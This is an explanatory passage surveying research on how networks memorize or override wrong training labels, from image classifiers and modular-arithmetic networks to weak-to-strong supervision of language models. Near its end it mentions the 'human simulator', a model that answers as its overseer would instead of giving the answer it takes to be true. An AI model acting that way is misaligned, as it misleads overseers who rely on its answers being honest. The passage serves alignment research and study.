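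Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that memorized mistakes were not confined to a network's last layers. They trained ResNets and a transformer on images with 10% of the labels wrong, then reset one layer at a time to an earlier state. Resetting the last layers hardly affected the memorized labels, and the layers that mattered varied between networks. They also erased individual layers of a small ResNet and retrained each erased layer using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels, so the rest of the network must have held enough information to produce them.

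Testing individual units gave a clearer result. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important units for a given image, one by one, until the network's prediction changed. In the convolutional layers, a unit is a whole channel, which applies one small set of weights across the image. The prediction changed after an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The units were scattered over many layers, and removing those for a mislabelled image did less damage to the network's other predictions. This resembles the linear example, in which the model uses a few private weights to store each random mistake and the shared signal to classify all the cats.

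The two accounts of where memorization happens conflict less than they seem to. Stephenson and colleagues asked where the network stops grouping images by their true class, while Maini and colleagues asked which parts it needs to produce the wrong label. A few units in early layers could mark an image as an exception without changing how those layers group images overall.

Maini and colleagues then built a network designed to make what it had memorized easy to remove. Some units were always on. Each training image also had its own small set of units, which were on only when the network was training on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the image-specific units.

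| Images | Wrong labels repeated, before → after | Correctly labelled training images right | New images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The gain of 3.4 points on new CIFAR-10 images suggests that the memorized labels had hurt accuracy somewhat. The network also stopped correctly classifying about 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Across the datasets, most of the images lost in this way were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original collection. So the units that stored mistakes also stored legitimate exceptions, as Feldman and Zhang's argument would predict.

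Maini and colleagues offer another, less convincing sign of harm. While the network was memorizing the wrong labels, those labels and the correct ones pulled the weights of every layer in nearly opposite directions. But the two pulls have to cancel out whenever training has almost stopped changing the weights, whether or not memorization hurts accuracy on new images.

### Reading the true class from inside

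A network that classifies images poorly after training on wrong labels may still represent them well. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained only on random labels can learn features that help with a later task, although specialization in the later layers sometimes hurts performance on that task.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much a network still knows about the true classes after it has fitted corrupted labels. Their method reads a chosen layer and bypasses the network's own answer:

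1. Feed the training images through the network and record the layer's output for each one.
2. For each class, take the images that carry its label, wrong ones included, and find the main directions in which their outputs vary.
3. For a new image, measure the angle between its output and each class's set of directions, and choose the class with the smallest angle.

Neither the network nor this procedure has access to the true labels. In one set of runs, Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew 80% of the labels at random, which changed about 72% of all the labels. A feed-forward network trained on MNIST then classified 34% of new digits correctly, while the procedure, applied to the network's later layers, classified over 80% correctly. A convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing got 25% right, and the procedure got about 75%. Leaving aside runs with fully random labels, the procedure was more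 accurate than the network on at least one layer in every combination of network, dataset and noise level they tried, except for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels redrawn.

Liu and Lu found the same kind of hidden knowledge in their arithmetic networks, but in image classifiers it is harder to tell how much of it the network learned. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so some of the information could have passed through the layers unchanged from the image. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also applied the procedure to the raw images. It often worked better on later layers, so the networks had added something useful. How much the procedure improves on the network's final answers also depends on how long the network trained. On MNIST, a network stopped at its best point got more than 90% right even with 80% of the labels redrawn, so much of what the procedure recovered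 was accuracy the network had reached earlier in training and then lost.

The procedure works because the images with a given label still come from its true class more often than from any other, so that class shapes the main directions. Ketha and Ramaswamy corrupted labels only at random. If an overseer had instead labelled all the striped cats "dog", the network's outputs for those cats would help to define the directions for dogs, and the procedure could easily repeat the overseer's mistake. The procedure did much better when it was given the true labels after training, reaching 95% on MNIST even for a network trained on entirely random labels. The distinctions between classes were still present inside the network, but making full use of them required correct labels.

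## Small networks trained on arithmetic with corrupted answers

When a network classifies a new photograph correctly, it can be hard to tell whether it learned what defines the class or relied on a similar training picture. Clock arithmetic avoids this problem. The rule is exact, and sums usually wrap round at a prime such as 97, so every answer lies between 0 and 96 and a random guess is right only about 1% of the time. The network receives each number as a separate on–off unit, so it starts with no information that 13 comes after 12. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 problems, so an experimenter can train a network on some and test it on all the rest.

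A correct training item is 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. A corrupted one is 70 + 45 = 52, where the true answer is 18.

### How a network adds with waves

Researchers also know what the rule looks like inside a network that has learned it. Take a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has a weight for every possible first number, another for every possible second number and another for every possible answer. In networks that learn the rule, each of these three sets of weights forms a wave when it is laid out from 0 to 96. In 2023 Andrey Gromov worked out an exact solution of this kind for neurons that square their input. For a neuron with frequency *f*, the weights for first number *m*, second number *n* and answer *q* are proportional to

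cos(2πfm/p + a), cos(2πfn/p + b) and cos(2πfq/p + a + b)

where *p* is the number at which the sum wraps round, and *a* and *b* are shifts that vary at random from neuron to neuron. The network then computes its answer as follows:

1. The neuron adds its weights for *m* and *n* and squares the total. Among other terms, this produces cos(2πf(m + n)/p + a + b), which depends only on the sum of the two numbers.
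2. Multiplying by the weight for answer *q* gives ½cos(2πf(m + n − q)/p), plus terms that still contain the random shifts.
3. The network adds up the results from all its neurons. The terms with random shifts roughly cancel, which leaves

score of answer q ∝ sum over all frequencies f of cos(2πf(m + n − q)/p)

For the right answer, m + n − q is zero or a multiple of *p*, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, the cosines are a mix of positive and negative values that nearly cancel.

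These waves give the right answer to every problem, including those left out of training. They cannot produce 70 + 45 = 52, so a network that stores this mistake needs some weights that don't fit the wave pattern, and an experimenter can look for those weights.

### Rule and errors in one network

Doshi and colleagues mostly used networks with 500 squaring neurons, and varied both the share of problems in the training set and the share of those with corrupted answers. In a typical run, they trained on half the problems, about 4,700, and gave 35% of those a random answer. They sorted the results by how many training labels the network matched and how many new sums it got right. With 35% of the labels corrupted, their cut-offs were:

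| Outcome | Training labels matched | New sums right | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Mostly stored |
| Partial inversion | 70–90% | At least 90% | Some stored, some ignored |
| Full inversion | Under 70% | At least 90% | Ignored |
| Memorization | At least 90% | Under 90% | Stored, but without the rule |

"Inversion" means that the network did better on new sums than on its own training labels, the reverse of the usual order. A typical network reached coexistence with no weight decay, partial inversion with a weight decay of 5 and full inversion with 15. Memorization occurred when there were too few training problems or too many wrong answers. With ample training data, a network could correct some of the wrong labels even without regularization.

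To find where the coexisting networks kept the errors, Doshi and colleagues gave each neuron a periodicity score. They split each of its three sets of weights into waves of different frequencies. If *s_f* is the share of the total power at frequency *f*, the score for one set is

score = sum over all frequencies f of (s_f)²

and the neuron's score is the average over its three sets. The score is 1 if all the power is at one frequency, and about 0.01 if it is spread evenly over 97 of them. In the coexistence networks, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

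Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network repeated fewer and fewer of the wrong labels but still solved new sums. Its agreement with the training labels levelled off at about 65%, the share of labels that were correct. When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, the network lost the ability to solve new sums but kept repeating the wrong labels.

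Removing the periodic neurons from a network with partial inversion made it repeat more of the wrong labels. The network had evidently stored some errors that those neurons were outweighing. Its scores for the possible answers fit this explanation. On corrupted problems, the true answer and the wrong one from the training set both scored clearly above the rest, and the network gave whichever scored higher.

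### How regularizers suppress stored errors

Weight decay and dropout both increased the number of periodic neurons and reduced the number of non-periodic ones. With enough of either, almost none of the non-periodic neurons remained, so the network followed the rule even on problems with corrupted labels.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain why weight decay has this effect. Let *U*, *V* and *W* be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's three sets of weights. Early in training, once the three waves are in step, they change at approximately

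dU/dt = C·V·W − λU

and likewise for *V* and *W*, where *λ* is the weight decay. Each wave therefore strengthens the other two, while weight decay shrinks all three. If all three have strength *s*, they grow only when C·s is greater than *λ*. A few neurons start above this threshold and become strongly periodic, while the rest shrink towards zero. Wang and colleagues found that correctly labelled problems supplied nearly all the growth of the periodic neurons. Random wrong labels pull in no consistent direction, but they lower *C* by reducing the share of correct labels, so fewer neurons pass the threshold.

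Wang and colleagues tested several amounts of weight decay on networks trained with 10% wrong labels. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label and solved almost no new sums. At 0.0001, it fitted every label and solved nearly all new sums. At 0.0005, it still solved new sums but did not fit the wrong labels. At 0.001, it failed to learn at all. These values are not comparable with those of Doshi and colleagues, who used a different training set-up, but the order of the outcomes is similar. With too much weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' networks also failed, first learning the rule and then losing it as their weights shrank.

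Dropout works because the network stores the rule redundantly. Addition with 97 numbers requires only 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have about ten for each. Switching some neurons off at random therefore does little harm to the rule, but it does more harm to a stored error, which depends on particular neurons. BatchNorm, a third method, rescales each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, this factor was larger for periodic neurons, so the others remained but had little influence on the answer.

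With regularization, the network first memorized the errors and later dropped them. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both its training labels and new sums, and then its agreement with the training labels suddenly fell to about 65%. Stopping training early helps image classifiers ignore wrong labels, but here it could have left the memorized errors in place.

Weight decay was also the only one of the three methods that worked reliably beyond this small network. Doshi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers and found that more weight decay again made the input weights more periodic and the network less likely to repeat errors. They never got a transformer to ignore all the errors without weight decay. A little dropout let the transformers learn the rule while memorizing the errors, but dropout rates above 10% mostly prevented them from learning either. A three-layer feed-forward network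 with BatchNorm learned the rule but still memorized the errors. Weight decay also made a network trained on handwritten digits ignore wrong labels, while dropout lowered its accuracy.

When Doshi and colleagues replaced their squared-error objective with cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers and language models, the networks ignored corrupted answers only within a narrow range of weight decay. Above that range, they learned nothing useful.

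### Recovering the rule when most answers are wrong

Liu and Lu trained networks on half of the 12,769 problems that can be made from 113 numbers, using cross-entropy and up to 80% wrong labels. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons, mostly ReLUs, a common type that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. At the highest noise level, about 1,280 training problems had the right answer and about 5,100 had a wrong one. But the wrong answers were spread evenly over 112 possibilities, so a problem was still 28 times as likely to have the right label as any particular wrong one.

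Very wide networks did better on new sums than networks just large enough to fit all the labels, presumably because extra neurons let a network store the errors while disturbing the rule less. In networks with squaring neurons, extra width helped only up to a point. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that going from 500 to 5,000 neurons greatly helped ReLU networks but slightly hurt networks with squaring neurons.

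At 80% noise, even wide ReLU networks did poorly on new sums. Liu and Lu raised their accuracy to nearly 100% by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. They identified that frequency from the neuron's answer weights and kept it in all three sets of the neuron's weights. When they instead removed that frequency and kept the rest, the network could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but did badly on new sums.

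Replacing the neurons' ReLU function with squaring after training gave further evidence for the hidden rule. The network did at least as well on new sums and repeated fewer wrong labels. The learned waves apparently suited the exact solution for squaring neurons, even though the network had never used squaring in training.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) independently found a similar hidden rule. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the problems with 97 numbers. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the networks got 0.40% of new sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read off each neuron's main frequency and the shifts of its three waves, and built a new network from ideal waves with those values. The new network got 95.8% right.

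Swaroop's choice of waves could itself have supplied the rule, so Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights as a check. The result was no better than guessing. The network must therefore have learned the frequencies and shifts that made the solution work, although Swaroop chose its form.

This method requires knowing what form the rule takes, which is rarely possible for anything an overseer would want to teach. Liu and Lu also point out that the two parts do not add up to the original network, because the neurons respond to the total of their inputs and not to each part separately.

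They also tried a version of the method on a transformer that had fitted all its training labels, right and wrong. They kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the layer that turns the transformer's internal state into scores for the possible answers.

| | Correct training labels matched | Wrong training labels matched | New sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
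| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

Filtering removed most of the memorized errors but did not fully restore the rule. The transformer still repeated more than a third of the wrong labels.

### Why the wrong labels came first

In most of the image experiments, networks learned the patterns that many pictures share before they memorized wrong labels. But Liu and Lu found that at the very start of training, their networks matched the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, especially when few labels were wrong.

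Liu and Lu attribute this partly to training on the whole dataset at each step. Each step then includes the same wrong labels, so their effects accumulate. With small batches, the wrong labels change between steps, and an adjustment that helps to fit one set seldom helps with another. Liu and Lu also calculated that each mislabelled problem gained more from a step than each correctly labelled one, even though the two groups' effects partly opposed each other.

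Wang and colleagues offer a more specific reason. Problems that share a number also share weights, so training on 20 + 30 affects 20 + 45. If two such problems have the same label, training on one helps the network learn the other. Random labels sometimes match in this way, but correct labels never do for problems that share their first number, since 20 + *n* is different for every *n*.

Wang and colleagues counted these coincidences. If a share *α* of the labels is wrong, and all possible problems are in the training set, a problem has on average this many others that share both its label and one of its numbers:

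- about 2 if its own label is wrong
- about 2*α* if its own label is correct

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a mislabelled problem gets ten times as much of this early help as a correctly labelled one. The advantage doesn't last, because the correct labels also fit the waves, which form more slowly but help with every problem.

Liu and Lu report the same early order on handwritten digits, but this evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct labels after one step, so it was misreading nearly every digit. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, such a network would match about 10.8% of them by chance.

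A network can also start to learn the rule internally while it is memorizing its training labels, before it can solve new sums. Swaroop examined networks when they first matched 99% of their training labels. The networks solved almost no new sums, but the waves extracted from them gave correct answers to 85% of new sums when all the training labels were correct and 68% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

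### Are the rule and the errors in different neurons?

Doshi and colleagues concluded that separate groups of neurons in their network handled the rule and the errors. Liu and Lu tested this by ranking neurons and keeping however many of the top-ranked ones gave the best accuracy on a separate set of problems. They ranked the neurons first by periodicity and then by how strongly each could affect the answer, a measure that does not require knowing the form of the rule.

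Both rankings helped somewhat, mostly when few labels were wrong, but far less than filtering frequencies did. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards didn't make up the difference. Liu and Lu concluded that the rule was spread across the whole network, including neurons that also helped store errors.

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Doshi and colleagues' network solved nearly all new sums even before pruning, so its periodic neurons already held a complete version of the rule. Under heavy noise, Liu and Lu's networks had fewer strongly periodic neurons, and many others both carried a weak wave and helped store errors. Deleting those neurons removed the errors but also part of the rule. Networks may therefore store the rule and the mistakes in separate neurons only when they have enough correct examples.

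Du and colleagues found the rule and the memorized errors more closely mixed in the small transformer they had trained on four-digit sums. When it had memorized a wrong answer, the network still worked out the sum and then overrode the result. They read a provisional first digit of the answer from each of its four layers. On these sums, the third layer gave the true digit about half the time and the wrong one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the true one.

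The network used the same neurons to add and to override correct sums with memorized errors. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564, and after the network memorized this error, the neuron's response to that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its responses to other sums became a little noisier but kept their general pattern. When Du and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with those from a copy of the network from before it had memorized the errors, most of the memorized errors disappeared and answers to new sums were unaffected. This procedure doesn't require knowing the form of the rule, but it has limited practical value because the earlier copy could already add correctly by itself.

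In a second task, a transformer learned facts such as "Drew is Adam's mentor" and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", some of which had wrong answers in training. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal state, it also became worse at repeating the wrong answers. The network partly relied on the rule's intermediate steps to retrieve these answers, although it could have memorized them without working out who the mentor was. In the two-route theory of irregular verbs, by contrast, a stored exception blocks the rule.

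### An architecture that cannot store some errors

Liu and Lu also built a network that used the same weights for the first and second numbers, so it had to give the same answer to 20 + 30 and 30 + 20. Random errors usually break this symmetry. If the training set has the right answer for one order and a wrong answer for the other, the network can't match both.

This alone did not make the network ignore the errors. Its accuracy on new sums rose and fell irregularly as Liu and Lu added neurons. With stronger weight decay, the network ignored the errors and solved new sums well. When Liu and Lu gave both orders of a problem the same wrong answer, wide enough networks memorized all the errors, as an ordinary network would.

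The design's symmetry has a drawback. If 20 + 30 has a wrong label and 30 + 20 is not in the training set, a network that stores the first mistake must make it on the second problem too. Building a true fact about the task into a network can therefore keep it from storing some errors but make it spread others to new problems.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Doshi and colleagues, Liu and Lu, Swaroop, and Du and colleagues all used random errors, so their results don't show what would happen if an overseer made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The frequency filter can't separate a correct rule from an incorrect one of the same form. If the overseer's answers were usually one too high, for example, waves with slightly different shifts would compute m + n + 1 as easily as m + n, and the filter would extract the overseer's mistake as the rule.

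Wang and colleagues came closest to testing patterned errors in clock arithmetic by replacing random wrong labels with the output of a fixed formula. For numbers *x* and *y*, the wrong answer was *x* + 5(*y* − *x*) or *x* + 3(*y* − *x*), wrapped around at 113, depending on whether *y* − *x* was a remainder left by dividing a square number by 113. Like the correct rule, this formula never gives the same answer to two problems that share a first or second number, so the wrong labels no longer reinforced each other by coincidence.

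The network now made faster early progress on whichever labels were in the minority, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, rather than always starting with the wrong ones. But they measured only how well the network fitted its training labels early on, not whether it applied the wrong formula to new problems. Their network also could not learn that formula accurately, which makes the formula a poor model of a mistake like forgetting to carry.

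Errors clearly spread in some of the experiments in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), where small transformers acted as their own overseers. One transformer first trained on correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the units first. It then answered slightly longer problems, trained on its own answers, and repeated this with longer and longer numbers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had checked the answers it trained on.

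The same procedure failed for multiplication and for finding the shortest path through a maze, because mistakes from one round led to more mistakes in the next. A model's own mistakes are likely to recur on similar problems, unlike the random errors in the other experiments. Lee and colleagues got the procedure to work by using answer length and majority votes to discard suspect answers. Neither filter required the right answers, but a majority vote can't catch a mistake that most of the voters share.

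## Strong language models supervised by weaker ones

A network that starts from random weights has to learn a rule from its training labels alone. A pretrained language model may already know much of the rule, in which case the labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far this helps when the overseer is less capable than the model it trains. They worked at OpenAI and expected future models to produce work that people can't reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. In their experiments a small language model stood in for the human overseer and a larger one stood in for the future model:

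1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels from half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Use the supervisor to label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels only.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the student's ceiling.

If the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

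PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of new questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

### How much of the gap students closed

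The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics. They also gave the models chess puzzles and a reward-modelling task, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot responses human raters preferred.

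Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by widely varying amounts. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2. On chess, the share of the gap closed (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The reward modelling result is the least encouraging for alignment, which relies heavily on reward models.

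Burns and colleagues used the smallest model to train a slightly larger one, then used that model's labels to train the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised the PGR on chess, especially for large students, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. An extra round of fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised the PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 points.

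A student can have a high PGR without learning much from its supervisor, because the measure also counts what the student could do beforehand. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor, a model with one billion weights, got 43.1% of multiple-choice questions right. A related model with 13 billion weights got 73.8% right without fine-tuning and 81.2% after fine-tuning on correct labels, so its PGR was about 81% before training began. Training on the weak labels raised its accuracy to 74.7% and its PGR to about 83%. Burns and colleagues found that some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

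Pretraining may also have made the language tasks unusually easy to teach. The models' training data probably included similar questions from the internet, along with people's answers, whereas a future model might have abilities that nobody had demonstrated in text. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and the students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without labels. The researchers trained only a single layer of weights on top of each DINO model, using AlexNet's answers.

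| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, convolutional | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, transformer | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Neither student had seen class labels before AlexNet supplied them, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the labels in pretraining. The transformer became more accurate than the convolutional student, but it had a larger gap to close between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach with correct labels, and it closed a smaller share of that gap.

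### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which also rewards the student for sticking to its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the student trains towards this probability of "yes":

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own verdict

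The student's verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and α is its weight in the target. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the student's verdict is "no" and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training then pushes the student towards a fairly confident "no", against its supervisor's label.

Once α is above one half, the target favours the student's verdict on every question, and the supervisor's label affects only how strongly. The supervisor has the most influence at the beginning, because α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The method also uses the outside knowledge that about half the correct answers in each dataset were "yes". Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of the student's verdicts in each batch were "yes" too.

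For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and sometimes hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size. One would expect this if the method works by relying on the student's own predictions, since that can help only where those predictions are better than the supervisor's labels.

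Stronger weight decay and dropout did not significantly improve the students' performance, although weight decay had made Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks ignore wrong answers. Burns and colleagues, whose students were surprisingly bad at fitting their supervisor's labels, suggest that regularization might matter more for students that can fit them well.

### Evidence that students copy mistakes

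With unlimited data, a student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would make all the same mistakes and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students move toward this during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on new items often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. It had not yet seen any item twice, so these were probably spread errors rather than stored ones, meaning that the student had learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applied them to new questions.

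Stopping training at the best moment would have avoided some of the damage. Compared with training to the end, it would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But finding that moment takes correct labels, which an overseer who makes mistakes doesn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions didn't require correct labels, but on the language tasks it left the PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment would have.

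Burns and colleagues also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to new questions. If the supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student agrees with it on 80%, both can be right on at most 70% of the questions, so they must share mistakes on at least 10%. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students did share some of its mistakes. The students may not have copied all of these, since some questions are hard enough to mislead both models.

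Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. On yes-or-no questions, this partly just means that larger students were more accurate, because a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. The result still goes against the simple expectation that more capable models will copy their overseers more faithfully.

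It also seems to conflict with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture that more capable image classifiers reproduce finer patterns in wrong labels. The length of training may explain the difference, since their classifiers trained until they matched every label, while the student language models went through the data only once or twice. A large student might behave more like the image classifiers if it trained for longer or if its supervisor's mistakes were easier to recognize.

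After this training, a student still represents some of the correct answers it fails to give. Burns and colleagues read answers from the last layer of the largest models with a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained to pick out one kind of information. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time before any fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned only on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the network, but training the probe to read them still required correct labels.

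### Equal error rates, different mistakes

Human overseers may make different kinds of mistakes than small language models do, so Burns and colleagues ran three more experiments in which they controlled the mistakes.

In the first experiment, Burns and colleagues trained only linear probes on a language model's internal description of each question in a science dataset, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor used the first part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. Despite having more information, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor and copied many of its errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's error rate. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

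They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels from one such supervisor. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the patterned ones, as in the linear example with mislabelled cats.

The second experiment used fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same share of mistakes as a real weak supervisor. In each set, they changed the correct labels of different items:

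- items chosen at random
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the items about which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the items that this model got right with the most confidence

The resulting PGR varied widely, even though all the label sets were equally accurate. Students trained on labels from a real weak model often improved at first and later picked up its errors. They picked up errors much sooner when these were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

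Wrong labels on the longest prompts are harmful for the same reason as an overseer who never carries. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the longest 30% of prompts are all mislabeled, and no correct example contradicts the pattern. A language model can quickly learn the rule "Give the opposite answer to long questions." Burns and colleagues warn that the random errors offer little reassurance, because they are easy to overcome but unlike the mistakes people make.

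In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by stating the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect", and then asking for the student's own verdict. The student could match every label by repeating the supervisor's verdict.

| Average PGR | Original prompts | Prompts that state the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
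| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but on average it recovered less than 5% of the gap. The students presumably knew as much about the questions as before, so the difference was in how easily they could predict the supervisor.

This setup is artificial, but the ease of copying could matter a lot with human overseers. Burns and colleagues' students had not learned in pretraining to imitate small language models, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict people's judgements very well, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main results may be too optimistic for this reason. Alignment researchers use the term *human simulator* for a model that answers as its human overseer would, instead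 of giving the answer it takes to be true.

### Which errors a student inherits

Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest that students copy the mistakes they can easily learn. This agrees with Li and Cai's formula for linear students, which inherit only the part of the supervisor's error that they can express. For example, a student that can only fit a straight line to the supervisor's data points will copy errors that tilt the whole trend, but errors scattered evenly above and below the trend will cancel out.

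The table breaks down Li and Cai's example of two equally accurate groups, each with two supervisors. A separate student learns from each supervisor. Even with perfect labels, a student would have a squared error of 2, perhaps because the true relationship is slightly curved.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's squared error | Part the student can express | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first | 8 | 0 | 2 |
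| Group 1, second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Group 1, average** | **5** | **1** | **3** |
| Group 2, first | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Group 2, second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Group 2, average** | **5** | **4** | **6** |

In the first group, the supervisor with the larger error is the better teacher, because the student filters out all of that supervisor's mistakes. A student beats its supervisor only if the error it filters out is larger than the error it would have with perfect labels, which is 2 here.

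The supervisors' answers alone aren't enough to tell in advance which kind of supervisor one has. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ but each of two supervisors answers every question the same way in both. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor in one situation and does worse than it in the other. Without any correct labels, no procedure is guaranteed to tell the situations apart better than chance. With enough correct labels, one can tell them apart, and the number needed depends on how many ways of combining the supervisors remain in doubt, not on the size of the student.

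The theory fits the linear probes well but applies less directly to language models. A large model can express almost any pattern that a small one produces, so if it filters out mistakes, something other than a lack of capacity must be stopping it from learning them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations that theorists have proposed: the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization, and stopping before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. It adds a fourth factor, the number of examples that the supervisor labels. To isolate this factor, it analyses linear models in which student and supervisor can express the same functions and the student trains to convergence without regularization.

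Whatever the mechanism, a student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a bound for classifiers:

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

Here *D* measures how far the student's predicted probabilities differ from the supervisor's, and *C* is a constant. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes *D*, and the smaller *D* gets, the less room the student has to be better or worse than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues prove a similar bound for calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will become overconfident too.

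Label refinement, in which the student writes new labels after seeing some of the supervisor's answers and then trains on them, may still leave errors. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse a simplified language model that infers which of several hidden concepts a question calls for and answers on that basis. The supervisor's examples improve this inference, but the model still gives some weight to wrong concepts. In their analysis, both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave an error that more data doesn't remove. They show that a different procedure would converge on the truth, but describe it as idealized and perhaps impractical for real tasks.

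### Choosing which labels to trust

If some weak labels do more harm than good, leaving them out might help. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were.

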